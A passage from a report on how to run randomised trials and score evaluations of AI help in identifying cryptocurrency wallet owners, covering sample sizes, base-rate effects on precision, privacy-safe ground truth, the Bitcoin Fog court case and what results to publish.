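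There appears to be no published randomised trial of people tracing funds or identifying wallet owners with and without an AI model, nor one in open-source investigation, the broader work of finding things out from public material. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (Palmieri, Ghanem and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 74 studies and found no shared benchmark. None of the papers on agents had tested how well human oversight of the agents works. *Operational Evidence Gaps for LLMs in Fraud Detection and Trust-and-Safety Workflows* (Gabani, 2026) examined 18 sources on fraud and investigation, only three of which had evidence involving human reviewers or users. Neither review is exhaustive, and companies may have run unpublished trials.

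The existing tests, such as those by Fu and colleagues and Ko and colleagues, compare software with software, but a trial with people could borrow from their designs. *ABF-Bench* divides an investigation into searching, recognising what a record means, assembling evidence and deciding what to report. Fu and colleagues log every transfer an agent sees and every transfer it submits, which shows whether the agent never found a record or found it and left it out. Similar logs of people's work would show which steps a model helps them with.

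Even a direct comparison between models and experts can mislead. Palmieri and colleagues describe a multiple-choice test of cybersecurity knowledge on which GPT-4o scored 91.25%, while 30 human experts averaged 72.24%. In another test, which followed the steps of real analysts' work, no model produced acceptable reports on complex attackers. The models are old, but a high exam score still doesn't show that a model can do an analyst's work.

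### What trials in other fields teach

Biology has the most developed trials of this kind, because AI companies worry that models could help novices make weapons. We can learn little about tracing from the trials' results, but their methods are useful.

Active Site, a research nonprofit, ran the longest of these studies in the summer of 2025. It gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to complete a set of tasks. Half could use the internet, and the other half could also use the best models then available. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports that 5.2% of the group with models completed all three core tasks, compared with 6.6% of the group without. The difference was not statistically significant.

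Too few people succeeded in the trial to show that the models were useless. The percentages represent four people out of 77 and five out of 76, so two more successes in the first group would have put it ahead. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without a model and 40.4% with one. They calculated afterwards that, with so few successes, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

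On finer measurements, the group with models did better on 21 of the 22 steps tracked and finished one of the tasks about six days sooner. Someone who fails an early step usually misses the later ones too, so the 22 results are not independent. But they suggest a modest benefit that the main measure was too coarse to detect. A tracing trial that counted only correct names could miss similar progress, such as narrowing down the possible owners.

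*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger effect on tasks that people could do at a computer. After statistical adjustment, novices answered about 5% of questions correctly with the internet alone and over 17% when they also had models. The success rate therefore rose a little over threefold, while the paper's headline figure of 4.16 is an odds ratio. Only ten people did the written and multiple-choice tasks, switching between working with and without models, and another 47 did the coding and other long tasks.

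Tracing is also done on a computer, so this study is the closer parallel. But a person could answer its questions by searching and reasoning, while many wallet owners' names are in files that only an exchange can open. Neither trial therefore predicts how much a model would help Dana's former partner.

On one task in Zhang and colleagues' study, models showed no benefit for novices, who scored 0.534 with them and 0.582 without. The researchers suspect this was because they gave everyone the key scientific paper, so nobody had to find it. In a tracing trial, giving participants a folder of relevant posts and records would likewise hide a model's effect if the model mainly helps people find such material.

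Amazon's study is the best example of deciding in advance what will count as uplift. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) had 527 participants write, but not carry out, plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. Experts then scored the plans without knowing who had used a model. The researchers had set a minimum and a maximum level of education for a "non-expert", because results depend heavily on who counts as one.

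An improvement counted as material only if it was statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons and equal to at least 10% of the scoring range. The 10% threshold prevents a trivial gain from counting as material just because a study is very large. Improvements met both conditions for only one of the four kinds of weapon, which is a reason not to assume that uplift in one field will carry over to another.

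A fixed 10-point rule would work poorly for tracing, though. If a model raised the share of wallet owners whom novices could name from 5% to 10%, the gain would be only five points, but it would expose twice as many people. An evaluator could still choose a threshold in advance, but should consider the number of potential victims when doing so.

Gupta and colleagues also measured help with starting a plan separately from help with improving one. One group planned with a model from the start, another planned without one, and a third planned without a model on the first day and used one to revise on the second. In at least one domain, the two kinds of help produced significant changes in opposite directions. A model might likewise give very different amounts of help to an investigator with a half-finished case and a stranger with only an address.

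No group revised its plans without a model on the second day, so some of the measured improvement could have come from the extra day. A tracing trial could fix this by giving everyone a second session and letting only half of them use the model in it.

A pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory shows why the difficulty of the task matters. Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, gave ten employees a laboratory task. Three of the five with a model completed it on their first attempt, compared with one of the five without. Even if the model had no effect, randomly splitting the ten employees into two groups of five would put at least three of the four who succeeded in the group with the model about 26% of the time.

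The researchers concluded that their task was too easy, since people without a model could often do it with a little help from staff. They recommend tasks that hardly anyone in the comparison group can finish, divided into parts so that people who fail one can still attempt the next. They also argue that such studies should describe how uplift happens instead of pursuing statistical significance. That is sensible for a study of ten people, and watching a few novices trace payments would be a good way to prepare a larger trial. But a company deciding whether to restrict a model also needs to know how large the effect is, and a study that small can't show this.

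### Why a well-run trial can still mislead

In *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who had run trials of this kind. Most were Americans outside the AI industry, but the problems they described are general, and several would affect a tracing trial.

A company can update a model during a study without telling the researchers. One interviewee's team noticed that the same model had begun refusing more requests. Hong and colleagues gave participants two new models partway through their eight weeks, so their result applies to a changing set of models rather than to any one model.

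*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) advises researchers to use one version of the model for the whole study. This makes the result easier to interpret, but the model may be out of date by the time the result is published. In an article for METR, one of the Active Site trial's authors points out that companies usually have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release, and proposes running large trials perhaps twice a year with quicker tests in between. That would work only if a company can still tighten a model's safeguards after release, which it can't do once people have downloaded the model.

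Two people can get very different results from the same model if one is more skilled at using it. Hong and colleagues gave everyone four hours of training, but 40% of the group with models never uploaded a picture to one. In Zhang and colleagues' study, models alone often outscored novices using them. On one set of questions, the models scored 0.492 and the novices 0.253.

A trial can therefore underestimate what a determined person would manage after months of practice. But in the task where Hong and colleagues could check, the heaviest users of the models did no better than the others. Researchers should measure people's experience with AI beforehand and balance it across the groups. They could also train some participants thoroughly, to see how much of the shortfall training removes.

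People in the comparison group are supposed to work without a model, but some may use one anyway. Suppose 20% of novices can identify an owner without a model and 50% can with one. If a fifth of the comparison group secretly uses a model and benefits fully, that group's success rate rises to 26%, and the measured uplift falls from 30 percentage points to 24.

Hong and colleagues blocked AI websites on the study's computers and network, but four of the 76 people in the comparison group admitted to occasionally using AI. Excluding these four did not change the conclusions. Paskov and colleagues' interviewees also suggest letting participants admit at the end that they broke the rules, without losing their pay. This would be especially useful if participants in a tracing trial worked at home, where researchers could not control the network.

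Ordinary web search now includes AI, so Zhang and colleagues had to tell their comparison group how to avoid the AI summaries in Google's results. Using a group that avoids them gives a clear measure of what AI adds in total, but few people now search that way. If the comparison group keeps the summaries, the trial measures only what a separate model adds to them, and a series of such trials can each find a small gain even when the total change is large.

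One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees compares this to a frog in slowly heating water. Evaluators could avoid the problem by including one group without AI in every trial, and another with the tools people ordinarily have that year.

Blinding participants is also difficult, because they know whether they have a model. Those who feel they got the worse tools may give up sooner. Researchers can at least avoid bias in grading by hiding each participant's group from the graders, as Hong and colleagues did.

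Finally, a trial can cover only a few ways of reaching a result. Novices who gain nothing from a model when they start with an address and look for its owner might still gain a great deal when they start with Dana and look for her address. A tracing trial should therefore test both directions.

### Whether to test novices or experts

Critics argue that novice trials test the wrong people, and that uplift among experts would give an earlier warning. Experts know what to ask a model and can recognise a bad answer, so they are likely to benefit first. If companies wait until novices succeed, the same model may already have been helping skilled criminals for some time.

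The main reply is that novices far outnumber trained investigators. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose that one adult in 10,000 would try to expose somebody's finances if it were easy. A country with 50 million adults would have 5,000 such people, but only two of them would be among its 20,000 trained investigators. However, a skilled criminal may do far more damage than a novice, and criminals can also hire or train an expert.

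How much weight to give a model's help to novices, compared with its help to experts, depends on the kind of harm. In biology, one skilled group could cause a catastrophe, so help to experts deserves great weight. Much of the harm from exposing wallet owners comes from many separate acts, often by people who know the victim. Few of these people are professional investigators, so a trial with novices tests the right population for this kind of harm.

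Expert uplift matters more for extortion and other crimes against many targets. With a model, an experienced investigator may identify hardly any more owners per hundred cases, but might finish those cases in a day instead of a month. Vendors' testimonials can't establish how much a model helps experts, so a trial should measure both their success rate and how many correct identifications they make in a fixed time.

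Trials of experts are harder to run because experts are harder to recruit, as METR's article notes, and differ more from one another. A former tax investigator and a security researcher may both be good at tracing but have little else in common. Researchers can account for these differences by comparing each expert's performance with and without a model. *Helpful or Harmful?* (2026) describes such a design for repairing software flaws. Each participant does two tasks with a model and two without, has web access throughout, and gets up to 30 minutes per task. Some participants do each task with a model and others do it without one, so an easy task can't favour either condition.

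If a trial tests each person both with and without a model, people may learn from the model and keep the benefit after losing access to it, which would make the model's contribution look too small. *Bridging Expertise Gaps* (2025), a study of people spotting fraudulent emails and network intrusions, found that participants who started with a model became more accurate when they later worked alone. Researchers can check for this by varying the order and testing whether people who used the model first do better without it than people who have not yet used it.

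Experts can also overestimate their ability to catch a model's errors. Palmieri and colleagues cite a small experiment in which ten professional threat hunters were as likely to believe AI-generated fake reports as genuine ones. Evaluators shouldn't assume that expertise protects people from a convincing but false identification.

### A trial for tracing

The following design is an illustration that nobody has run. It has five groups of people and one test of a model working alone. The people and the model would all receive the same targets, which are addresses whose owners had agreed to take part. The table shows two invented patterns of success rates that would support opposite conclusions.

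| Who | Tools | If reasoning is the main barrier | If data are the main barrier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | Web search and free blockchain viewers | 20% | 20% |
| Novices | The same, plus a general model | 50% | 25% |
| Novices | The same, plus a specialist tracing tool | 30% | 40% |
| Novices | The same, plus the tool and the model | 60% | 65% |
| Experts | The same, plus the tool | 70% | 70% |
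| No people | A general model with web search and the viewers | 55% | 25% |

The difference between the first two rows is the uplift that matters for Dana's former partner. In the third column, he gains 30 points from a general model without a specialist tool, which would support the view that AI makes exposure easy. In the fourth column, he gains only five points, while a novice who has the tool gains 25 from adding the model. That would support the view that access to data is the limiting factor, and would also suggest that a model could help a newly recruited police officer who has a licence.

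The expert group uses the specialist tool because most experts do. Part of the difference between experts and the novices in the first row would therefore come from the tool. Comparing experts with novices who have the same tool gives a better estimate of what training contributes.

The last row shows whether people using the model do worse than the model alone. In the third column, the model alone identifies 55% of owners, but novices using it identify 50%, perhaps because they overrule correct answers or stop too soon. In that case, better training for users or a simpler product could increase uplift without improving the model.

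A short time limit, such as half an hour, can also make a model that only speeds people up look as if it makes them more capable. Zhang and colleagues recorded people's best guess at regular intervals, which would let an evaluator distinguish greater speed from greater capability. If novices without a model reach the same success rate a few hours later, the model saved time but did not make novices more capable.

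### How much of the gap a model closes

A 30-point gain is easier to interpret next to the distance between novices and experts. One way to express this is

gap closed = (novice with AI − novice) / (expert − novice)

If novices succeed 20% of the time, novices with AI 50% and experts 70%, AI closes (50 − 20) / (70 − 20) = 60% of the gap between novices and experts. In the invented results where data are the main barrier, a general model alone raises the novices' success rate from 20% to only 25%, which closes (25 − 20) / (70 − 20) = 10% of the gap.

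In Zhang and colleagues' data, novices scored 0.051 on a test of practical virology knowledge without models and 0.277 with them, while experts without models scored 0.222. By this measure, models closed about 132% of the gap between novices and experts, which is more than 100% because the assisted novices outscored the experts. However, the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices had ample time. With more time, the experts might have scored higher, which would have lowered the figure.

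The measure also doesn't show how often anyone succeeds. Rates of 2%, 5% and 7% give a gap closed of 60% too, although even the experts fail 93% of the time. If experts are barely better than novices, the denominator is close to zero and a tiny gain can produce a very large percentage. In tracing, this could happen when nobody outside an exchange can see the records. Evaluators should therefore publish all three rates alongside the gap closed.

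The ratio is also less certain than the gain. With 36 people in each group and one target per person, the 30-point gain in the example would usually be statistically detectable, but the 95% range for the share of the gap closed would run from roughly 20% to nearly 100%. Such a trial could show that the model helps, but not whether it makes novices nearly as good as experts.

### How many people a trial needs

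A common approximation for comparing two success rates, p₁ and p₂, gives the number of people needed in each group:

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The constant 7.85 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real (80% power), at the usual 5% significance level. Kelly and colleagues recommend a stricter level of 0.5% for new claims about cause and effect, which raises the constant to about 13.3. The examples below assume each person attempts one target.

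| Success without a model | Success with a model | People per group at the 5% level | People per group at the 0.5% level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50% | about 36 | about 61 |
| 40% | 60% | about 94 | about 160 |
| 5% | 10% | about 430 | about 730 |

A trial needs over four times as many people to detect a rise from 5% to 10% as to detect a rise from 40% to 60%. Although the first rise is a doubling, the trial has to detect the absolute difference, which is only five points. With 94 people in each group, about five would succeed without a model and nine with one, a difference that could easily arise by chance. With 430 in each group, the expected numbers are about 22 and 43.

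Realistic tracing trials are likely to have low success rates, because novices can't find many owners' names. An evaluator could instead choose only volunteers whom the available material can identify. Success might then rise from 40% with existing tools to 60% with a model, and 94 people per group would be enough to detect the difference. But if only a tenth of all owners are identifiable, the rise across all owners would be only from 4% to 6%. The evaluator would need a separate estimate of that share before drawing conclusions about the public.

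Giving each person several targets also reduces the number of people needed, but not proportionally, because someone who does well on one target will probably do well on the others. If each person attempts m targets and the correlation between any two of their results is r, the number of people needed falls from n to n × [1 + (m − 1)r] / m. With ten targets each and a correlation of 0.3, each group needs about 160 people instead of 430. The evaluator would still need a varied set of targets, because if everyone attempted the same ten addresses, the result might not hold for others.

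A trial needs more people to compare two gains than to detect one. In the invented results where data are the main barrier, a trial with about 60 people per group could detect the 25-point gain from adding a model to the specialist tool. Showing that this gain is larger than the five-point gain from adding a model without the tool would take about 160 people per group. A smaller trial couldn't settle whether the tool or the model matters more.

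These numbers are achievable. The studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed had from under 20 to nearly 5,000 participants, with a median of 110. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, but it needed a laboratory and eight weeks of people's time. A tracing trial might need only laptops and a few days. According to METR's article, the main obstacle to running more trials is a shortage of skilled staff, not money.

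## How can identifications be checked and scored without exposing people?

A tracing trial in which 94 novices each try to name the owner of an address needs an answer key, but a list of addresses with their owners' names is what an extortionist would want. Testing on strangers' addresses avoids creating that list, but then the evaluator could confirm an answer only by investigating a stranger.

Lermen and colleagues faced this problem with the 33 scientists' redacted interviews, where they had to judge their agent's answers themselves. They rejected two of its 11 names because the transcripts contradicted the academics' public profiles. They defended the experiment partly by pointing out that an earlier paper had already attacked the same interviews. This defence is weak because a second attack can expose people the first one missed. On Hacker News and Reddit, they chose not to test any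 account whose owner was really hiding their identity.

### Where known answers can come from

An evaluator has five main sources of ground truth.

| Source | Main bias | Privacy cost | Could a model have seen the answers in training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts that name their owner, with the link removed | Favours people who made little effort to hide | Low, because the owners published the link | Yes |
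| One person's history, split in two | The halves are more alike than two separate accounts | Low, because the test needs no names | Yes, if the history was public |
| Records of seized services | Covers businesses that police caught, not private owners | High for the customers in the records | Probably not the records, but often news and court papers about them |
| Consenting volunteers with test accounts | Small numbers and staged behaviour | Low if nobody uses the accounts again | No, if the accounts are newer than the model |
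| Synthetic ledgers | Repeats the designer's assumptions | Almost none | No, if the evaluator generates a new one |

Lermen and colleagues used a language model to remove personal web addresses, social media handles and other direct identifiers from Hacker News accounts that linked to LinkedIn. The model left in employers, interests and the names of people the owner knew, since an anonymous person might mention those too. The researchers acknowledge that people who link to their LinkedIn profiles may never have cared about anonymity. They also suspect that most models have trained on Hacker News and Reddit, though probably not on LinkedIn. Because the removed links had been public, a model could have learned some of the answers in training.

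The nearest equivalent for wallets would be people who publish a donation address under their own names. Removing the link is harder here. The researchers could delete a forum user's handle, but a wallet test has to include the address, and a web search for it might turn up the page where the owner posted it. An evaluator would have to give testers a saved collection of pages that leaves that one out, which would make the test fairer but less like the open web.

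Few people link their accounts, so Lermen and colleagues also split individual Reddit histories into two artificial accounts, which let them check matches without knowing anyone's name. In their largest test of this kind, they divided 5,000 people's comments by date and removed a year's worth from the middle so that the two halves wouldn't discuss the same news. But a person posting under one username is probably more consistent than a person who keeps a public account and a secret one. The researchers also dropped 83 users because the model judged their comments inappropriate and refused to summarise them, and people who post such comments may have unusually good reasons to stay anonymous.

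An evaluator could split a wallet's payments in the same way, but the test would measure only whether a model can link two sets of payments. It would also have to run on an altered copy of the ledger, because the original payments remain public and an exact amount is often enough to find one.

Seized records, such as those Lubbertsen and colleagues used to check Chainalysis, are useful because the service they were seized from recorded which addresses it controlled. But they also describe the service's customers, many of whom the police may never have accused of anything. Researchers could hardly publish such data, so the results are hard for anyone else to check.

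Volunteers are the best way to test whether someone can name a private person. A volunteer could set up a new wallet, make a few payments and tell the evaluator the address. No model could have memorized the answer, and the volunteer could abandon the wallet afterwards. However, a new wallet has no off-chain cues unless the volunteer or the evaluator creates some, so the success rate would depend heavily on how revealing they made those cues.

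Volunteers' everyday wallets would give more realistic results but carry greater privacy risks. If Dana offered hers, the testers would also see her payment to the therapist, who hasn't agreed to take part. She couldn't withdraw as she might from a survey, because a tester who has learned which address is hers can read her payments for as long as the ledger exists, even if the evaluator deletes its files. People may also consent without realising how much a tester can find, as the shocked volunteers in the mass-profiling study evidently did.

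Synthetic ledgers avoid nearly all of this, but Lermen and colleagues write that it isn't clear how to construct realistic synthetic data for deanonymization. For example, if a designer makes every simulated wallet send its change to a new address, a rule that relies on this habit will look very accurate. Invented owners also have no presence on the web, so an agent that searches for one may name a real person who happens to fit the description.

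The most sensible plan is probably to combine three kinds of target. Staged test accounts could supply the main result for naming owners, a few volunteers' everyday wallets could show whether the test accounts were too easy, and synthetic targets could be generated in the very large numbers needed to measure rare errors.

### Why the base rate matters so much

Lermen and colleagues accept that their tests may overstate recall. They argue that the false positive rate should carry over to the real world, because a well-calibrated system should make no more wrong guesses about an average person than about the people they tested. This is only partly convincing, because someone who reveals little matches more people, and the system has to detect this and decline to guess. Even if the error rates carried over exactly, precision would not, because it also depends on how many targets have a correct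 answer.

Their formula makes this explicit:

Precision = π·TPR / (π·TPR + π·FMR + (1 − π)·FPIR)

- π is the base rate, the share of targets who have a true match among the candidates.
- TPR, the true positive rate, is the share of targets with a match for whom the system gives the right name. It is the same as recall.
- FMR, the false match rate, is the share of targets with a match for whom the system gives a wrong name.
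- FPIR, the false positive identification rate, is the share of targets without a match for whom the system gives any name.

The fraction is the number of correct names divided by the number of all names given, including wrong names for both targets who had a match and targets who had none.

Suppose that a system has a TPR of 0.45, an FMR of 0.01 and an FPIR of 0.005, and that 1% of targets have a match. These values are invented. They give

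Precision = (0.01 × 0.45) / (0.01 × 0.45 + 0.01 × 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.005) = 0.0045 / 0.00955 ≈ 47%

If there are 100,000 targets, 1,000 have a match. The system names 450 of these correctly and 10 wrongly. It also names someone for 495 of the 99,000 targets without a match. In total, 505 of its 955 names are wrong, even though it gave a name for only one in 200 of the targets without a match.

Keeping the same three error rates and changing only π gives very different results:

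| Share of targets with a match | Precision |
|---|---|
| 100% | 98% |
| 10% | 89% |
| 1% | 47% |
| 0.1% | 8% |

A developer who tested this system only on targets with a match could truthfully advertise 98% precision, even if most of the names it returned might be wrong when a customer ran it on random members of the public.

The right base rate, π, depends on who is searching. Dana's former partner knows that she owns bitcoin, so there is certainly an address to find, though he may not have access to the evidence that would identify it. A scammer working through a list of names doesn't know which of them own any. An evaluator should therefore choose a base rate that suits the threat, and report results for several if the right one is uncertain.

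Low base rates also require larger tests. To reach 90% precision when 1% of targets have a match, the system in the example would need an FPIR of about 0.0004, or one wrong name for every 2,500 targets without a match. If a system makes no errors in n independent attempts, the upper limit of its true error rate, with 95% confidence, is approximately 3/n. An evaluator would therefore need to test about 7,400 targets without a match, and see no errors, to show that the FPIR was low enough.

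A study with volunteers would be far too small. An evaluator could turn a volunteer's address into a target without a match by taking that volunteer off the list of candidates. But even if the system named nobody for any of 200 such targets, the FPIR could still be as high as 1.5%. Precision at a 1% base rate could then be as low as 23%, so about three of every four names could be wrong.

In their test with rare matches, Lermen and colleagues applied the formula only to simpler versions of their system for the split Reddit histories. The best version ranked its proposed matches by comparing them with one another, so each result depended on the other targets in the batch, and the formula can't adjust such results afterwards.

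### Credit for leaving an answer blank

In a test with 20 addresses, 10 of which have an owner on the candidate list, one tester might name five owners correctly and leave the rest blank. Another might name the same five but also name an owner for each of the 10 addresses whose owners aren't on the list. An evaluator who counts only correct names would give both testers the same recall, 50%, although the second wrongly named ten people.

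A blank is the right answer for an address without a match, so it should count as much as a correct name. The first tester then has 15 right answers out of 20 and the second has five. This total can also be misleading when few targets have a match, because a program that always leaves the answer blank gets nearly everything right. Evaluators should therefore report blanks separately for targets with and without a match.

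They should also penalise wrong names. Suppose that a right name earns one point, a blank earns nothing and a wrong name loses c points. A tester who is right with probability p expects to gain p − (1 − p)c points by answering, so answering pays only if

p > c / (1 + c)

If wrong answers carry no penalty, a tester can always guess without lowering their score. Suppose a correct answer earns one point and no answer earns zero. With a one-point penalty for wrong answers, a tester should answer only when the chance of being right is above 50%. With a nine-point penalty, the threshold is 90%. Setting the penalty requires a judgement about how much harm a wrong identification would do. A detective who will check a name before acting on it can tolerate more errors than a bank that will freeze the account.

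An agent may fail to name someone because it lacks evidence or because a safeguard stops it. Lermen and colleagues report 22 "refusals or abstentions" among the 33 scientists, which leaves it unclear how often each was the reason. If a safeguard was responsible, a model without one might have named more of the scientists.

Narrowing the candidates to a small anonymity set deserves some partial credit, but only if the owner is still in the set. Smirnov and colleagues point out that keeping only the accounts that fit every cue can eliminate all the candidates when one cue is imprecise. A wrong cue could also leave a single account that belongs to someone else. In tests with volunteers, an evaluator could check how often the set still contained the volunteer's account.

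### Whether stated confidence can be trusted

A person who receives a name from a model also needs to know how far to trust it. A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches its accuracy, so about 90% of the names it gives with 90% confidence are right. If only 60% are right, the user will take risks that the evidence doesn't justify.

A model's confidence scores can help separate right answers from wrong ones even if they aren't calibrated. If a model gave 99% confidence for every right answer and 98% for every wrong one, an evaluator with the answer key could set a cutoff between the two and remove every error, but a user who saw only "98%" would be badly misled. Lermen and colleagues used confidence scores to decide which matches to keep, so their good results at 99% precision don't show that a user could take the model's percentages literally.

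They did find that some signals of confidence were much better than others. In the Reddit histories, a close resemblance between two profiles in the search stage was a poor sign that the match was correct. Having a model compare and rank proposed matches worked better, but ranking needs a large batch of targets, so it doesn't help someone pursuing one person.

Calibration also depends on the base rate. The system in the worked example is right about 98% of the time when every target has a match. If its developer calibrated it on such a test, it would state about 98% confidence on average. If only 1% of targets then had a match, it would state the same confidence but be right 47% of the time. A developer who knows the new base rate can correct for this, but an ordinary user rarely knows it. The evaluator should therefore check calibration at the base rate users are likely to face.

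### The Bitcoin Fog case

Courts have had to decide whether they can rely on identifications whose error rate nobody has measured. The fullest example is *United States v. Sterlingov*, in which prosecutors accused Roman Sterlingov of running the mixer Bitcoin Fog. The journalists L33tz and Baydakova report that, according to the government, the mixer processed close to $336 million in bitcoin. An FBI expert and a Chainalysis expert used Reactor, Chainalysis's tracing program, to trace payments to the mixer and show that it had dealt with several illegal markets.

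Under Rule 702 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence, a party offering expert testimony must show that the testimony is more likely than not the product of reliable methods. Schwinger (2024), in *When blockchain analytics meet the 'Daubert' test*, notes that the official commentary on a 2023 amendment calls for judges to obtain an estimate of a method's error rate where possible. Sterlingov's lawyers argued that Reactor failed this standard because its rules had not been peer reviewed and nobody had reported its false positive rate.

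Chainalysis had kept no record of how often Reactor was wrong. The judge admitted the evidence anyway on 29 February 2024, finding that the software "easily clears the threshold for reliability".

The judge relied on several substitutes for an error rate, of differing strength. One of the government's experts testified that she was unaware of a "single false positive". This would be good evidence if someone had checked a known number of Reactor's attributions and counted the mistakes. Otherwise, it may mean only that nobody had told her of any, and a person whose address Reactor wrongly assigned to a criminal service might never find out.

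The FBI had also sent money through Bitcoin Fog and worked out by hand that five addresses belonged to it. Reactor had identified four of them, and Schwinger reports that it left out the fifth because of its cautious approach. This is a real test of recall, but because all five addresses belonged to the mixer, it couldn't measure how often Reactor assigns somebody else's address to the mixer, which was the defence's main complaint. Even for recall, four out of five is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 28% to 99%.

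The strongest support came from repeating the work. Another tracing company's software confirmed the results, and the defence's expert largely reproduced them. Agreement between tools is less reassuring if they share the same rules, since they may make the same mistakes, but it still makes a simple software fault or an analyst's carelessness less likely.

The defence's expert agreed that the shared-input rule was "highly reliable", but he called a second rule, which identifies a service by technical patterns in how it makes payments, "error-prone". The judge doubted this criticism because the expert's employer was developing a competing version of the same rule. That was a fair reason for caution, although Chainalysis also had a commercial interest at stake.

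On these facts, the ruling is defensible as a decision about what a jury may hear, but it is no substitute for a measured error rate. Lubbertsen and colleagues found few false positives in Chainalysis's data, but their study appeared the following year and covered three other services. Courts seem to find it easier to judge the witness than the method. Schwinger writes that the judge in *SEC v. Terraform Labs* excluded a blockchain expert who couldn't name any tool he had used in his professional work.

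The Department of Justice announced that the jury had found Sterlingov guilty on all counts. He was sentenced to 12 years and six months (IRS, *Bitcoin Fog operator sentenced for money laundering conspiracy*, 2024). On appeal, he argued that prosecutors had failed to tie him to a crime in Washington and had relied on circumstantial forensic evidence (Keely, *Bitcoin Fog Operator Fights Conviction Over Venue, Evidence*, 2025).

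The appeals court for the District of Columbia has since upheld the conviction. Law360's *DC Circ. Backs Bitcoin Fog Crypto Mixer Conviction* reports that the judges found the forensic evidence linking Sterlingov to the service reliable enough. Linking a person to a mixer is a different step from linking addresses to it, so the decision shouldn't be read as a general endorsement of Chainalysis's clustering.

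Unlike Sterlingov, a person whom a chatbot wrongly names as the owner of a wallet has no lawyers, no expert of their own and no hearings, and may not know that anyone asked about them.

### What to report and what to withhold

An evaluation of financial deanonymization should include enough detail for readers to work out how often the tested system's answers would be wrong in another setting. The entries below describe a hypothetical test of the system from the worked example.

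| What to report | Example |
|---|---|
| Targets | 1,000 with a match and 10,000 without, with the source of the answers |
| Recall | 45% |
| Precision at a stated base rate | 47% if 1% of targets have a match, with a likely range of 40% to 55% |
| Blanks | 540 of the 1,000 with a match, 9,950 of the 10,000 without |
| Refusals | None |
| Calibration | Of the names given with about 90% confidence, the share that were right |
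| Time | 6 minutes per target, plus 10 minutes to check each name |
| Cost | $3 per target, or about $670 per correct name at the stated base rate |
| Tools | Web search and a free blockchain viewer, with no specialist tracing tool |
| Model | Exact version, test dates and reasoning setting |

The cost per correct name is the price of one attempt divided by π × TPR, here $3 / (0.01 × 0.45), or about $667. When every target has a match, the same system costs less than $7 per correct name. Lermen and colleagues' figures of a few dollars come from a test of that kind. They are a fair guide to the cost of pursuing somebody known to be findable, but could greatly understate the cost of searching the public at random.

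The table should include the reasoning setting because changing it can change the same model's result, as it did for Lermen and colleagues. If an evaluator omits the setting, a later model might look better or worse than it is.

Deciding whether to publish the methods is harder. Lermen and colleagues had approval from ETH Zurich's ethics board and named none of the people they identified. They withheld their agent, its exact prompts and tool settings, their matching code and their processed data. The profiles were public when they collected them, but a released dataset would preserve the link between a person and an account even if that person later deleted the account.

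They justified publishing the paper by arguing that moderately skilled people could already do the same with available models, and that users and companies needed a warning before it became easier. This is consistent with withholding the code if the danger lies mainly in low cost, because releasing ready-made code would lower the cost much more than describing the risk would.

Smirnov and colleagues, by contrast, released their analysis code, so other researchers can check their Ethereum figures more easily than the forum results. Their main example was a simulated leak and they published no list of named owners, but their code could still help someone who had real leaked data.

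Investigators also have reasons to keep their methods secret. In a passage from the Sterlingov case reproduced by The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, the court said that each disclosure of how the government clusters transactions "ups the ante" in a contest between detection and evasion. But defendants can't properly challenge a method they aren't allowed to examine. A reasonable compromise is to let independent reviewers examine the code and data confidentially, and to publish the test design, the error counts and the items in the table.

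Names, addresses, working prompts and matched records should almost always stay private, but error rates rarely need the same protection. For example, Chainalysis could have counted Reactor's mistakes and published the total without revealing to money launderers how the program worked.

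## Who gains and who is harmed when tracing gets easier?

A fraud detective could ask a model about an address and use the answer to subpoena an exchange. Dana's former partner could ask the same model the same question about the same address, then go to Dana's home. Whether easier tracing does more good than harm therefore depends on who gets the help, what they already have and what they can do with a name.

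| Group | What they already have | What a model would probably add |
|---|---|---|
| Police and compliance staff | Legal powers or customer files, and often a specialist tracing tool | Speed, and a way for staff without training to start a case |
| Victims and journalists | The public ledger, their own records and sometimes a tip | Skill, but no power to freeze money or open files |
| Criminals and stalkers | Knowledge of a target, and sometimes stolen records | Cheap searching and matching |
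| States watching lawful activity | Everything the police have, plus bulk records | Enough labour to look at everyone |

Many of the same agencies belong in both the top and bottom rows. An agency moves from one row to the other when it shifts from identifying who took a victim's money to examining everyone else's spending.

### What police and victims get back

Tracing accounts for only part of the large sums in official recovery figures. In 2024 the FBI's recovery team tried to stop $848.4 million in fraudulent transfers and froze $561.6 million, or 66%. Most of this work involves contacting a bank before the money leaves, using account details that the victim supplies, and requires little tracing.

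Tracing contributed much more to the US Department of Justice's June 2025 action to forfeit $225.3 million in stablecoins. The Secret Service and the FBI used blockchain analysis to connect the money to investment scams, whose operators had spread it across a large network of addresses. The government still needed help from Tether, which issues the tokens.

The biggest seizures depend on information that isn't on the ledger. The $15 billion in bitcoin from the Cambodian case was already in US custody when prosecutors announced the charges, and they did not explain how the government had obtained the keys. London police secured 61,000 bitcoins by searching the home of a suspect who had drawn attention by trying to buy expensive property. Tracing can help prove where such coins came from, which matters for returning them to victims, but moving the coins requires the keys.

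None of these agencies credited AI. The US Treasury credited machine learning with recovering $1 billion in its 2024 financial year, but that software was looking for fraudulent cheques. The best documented use of an AI agent on stolen cryptocurrency is still in the Binance theft case, where the issuers could freeze their tokens without knowing the thief's name. Tracing probably accounts for a substantial share of recoveries, but the published figures are not enough to estimate AI's share.

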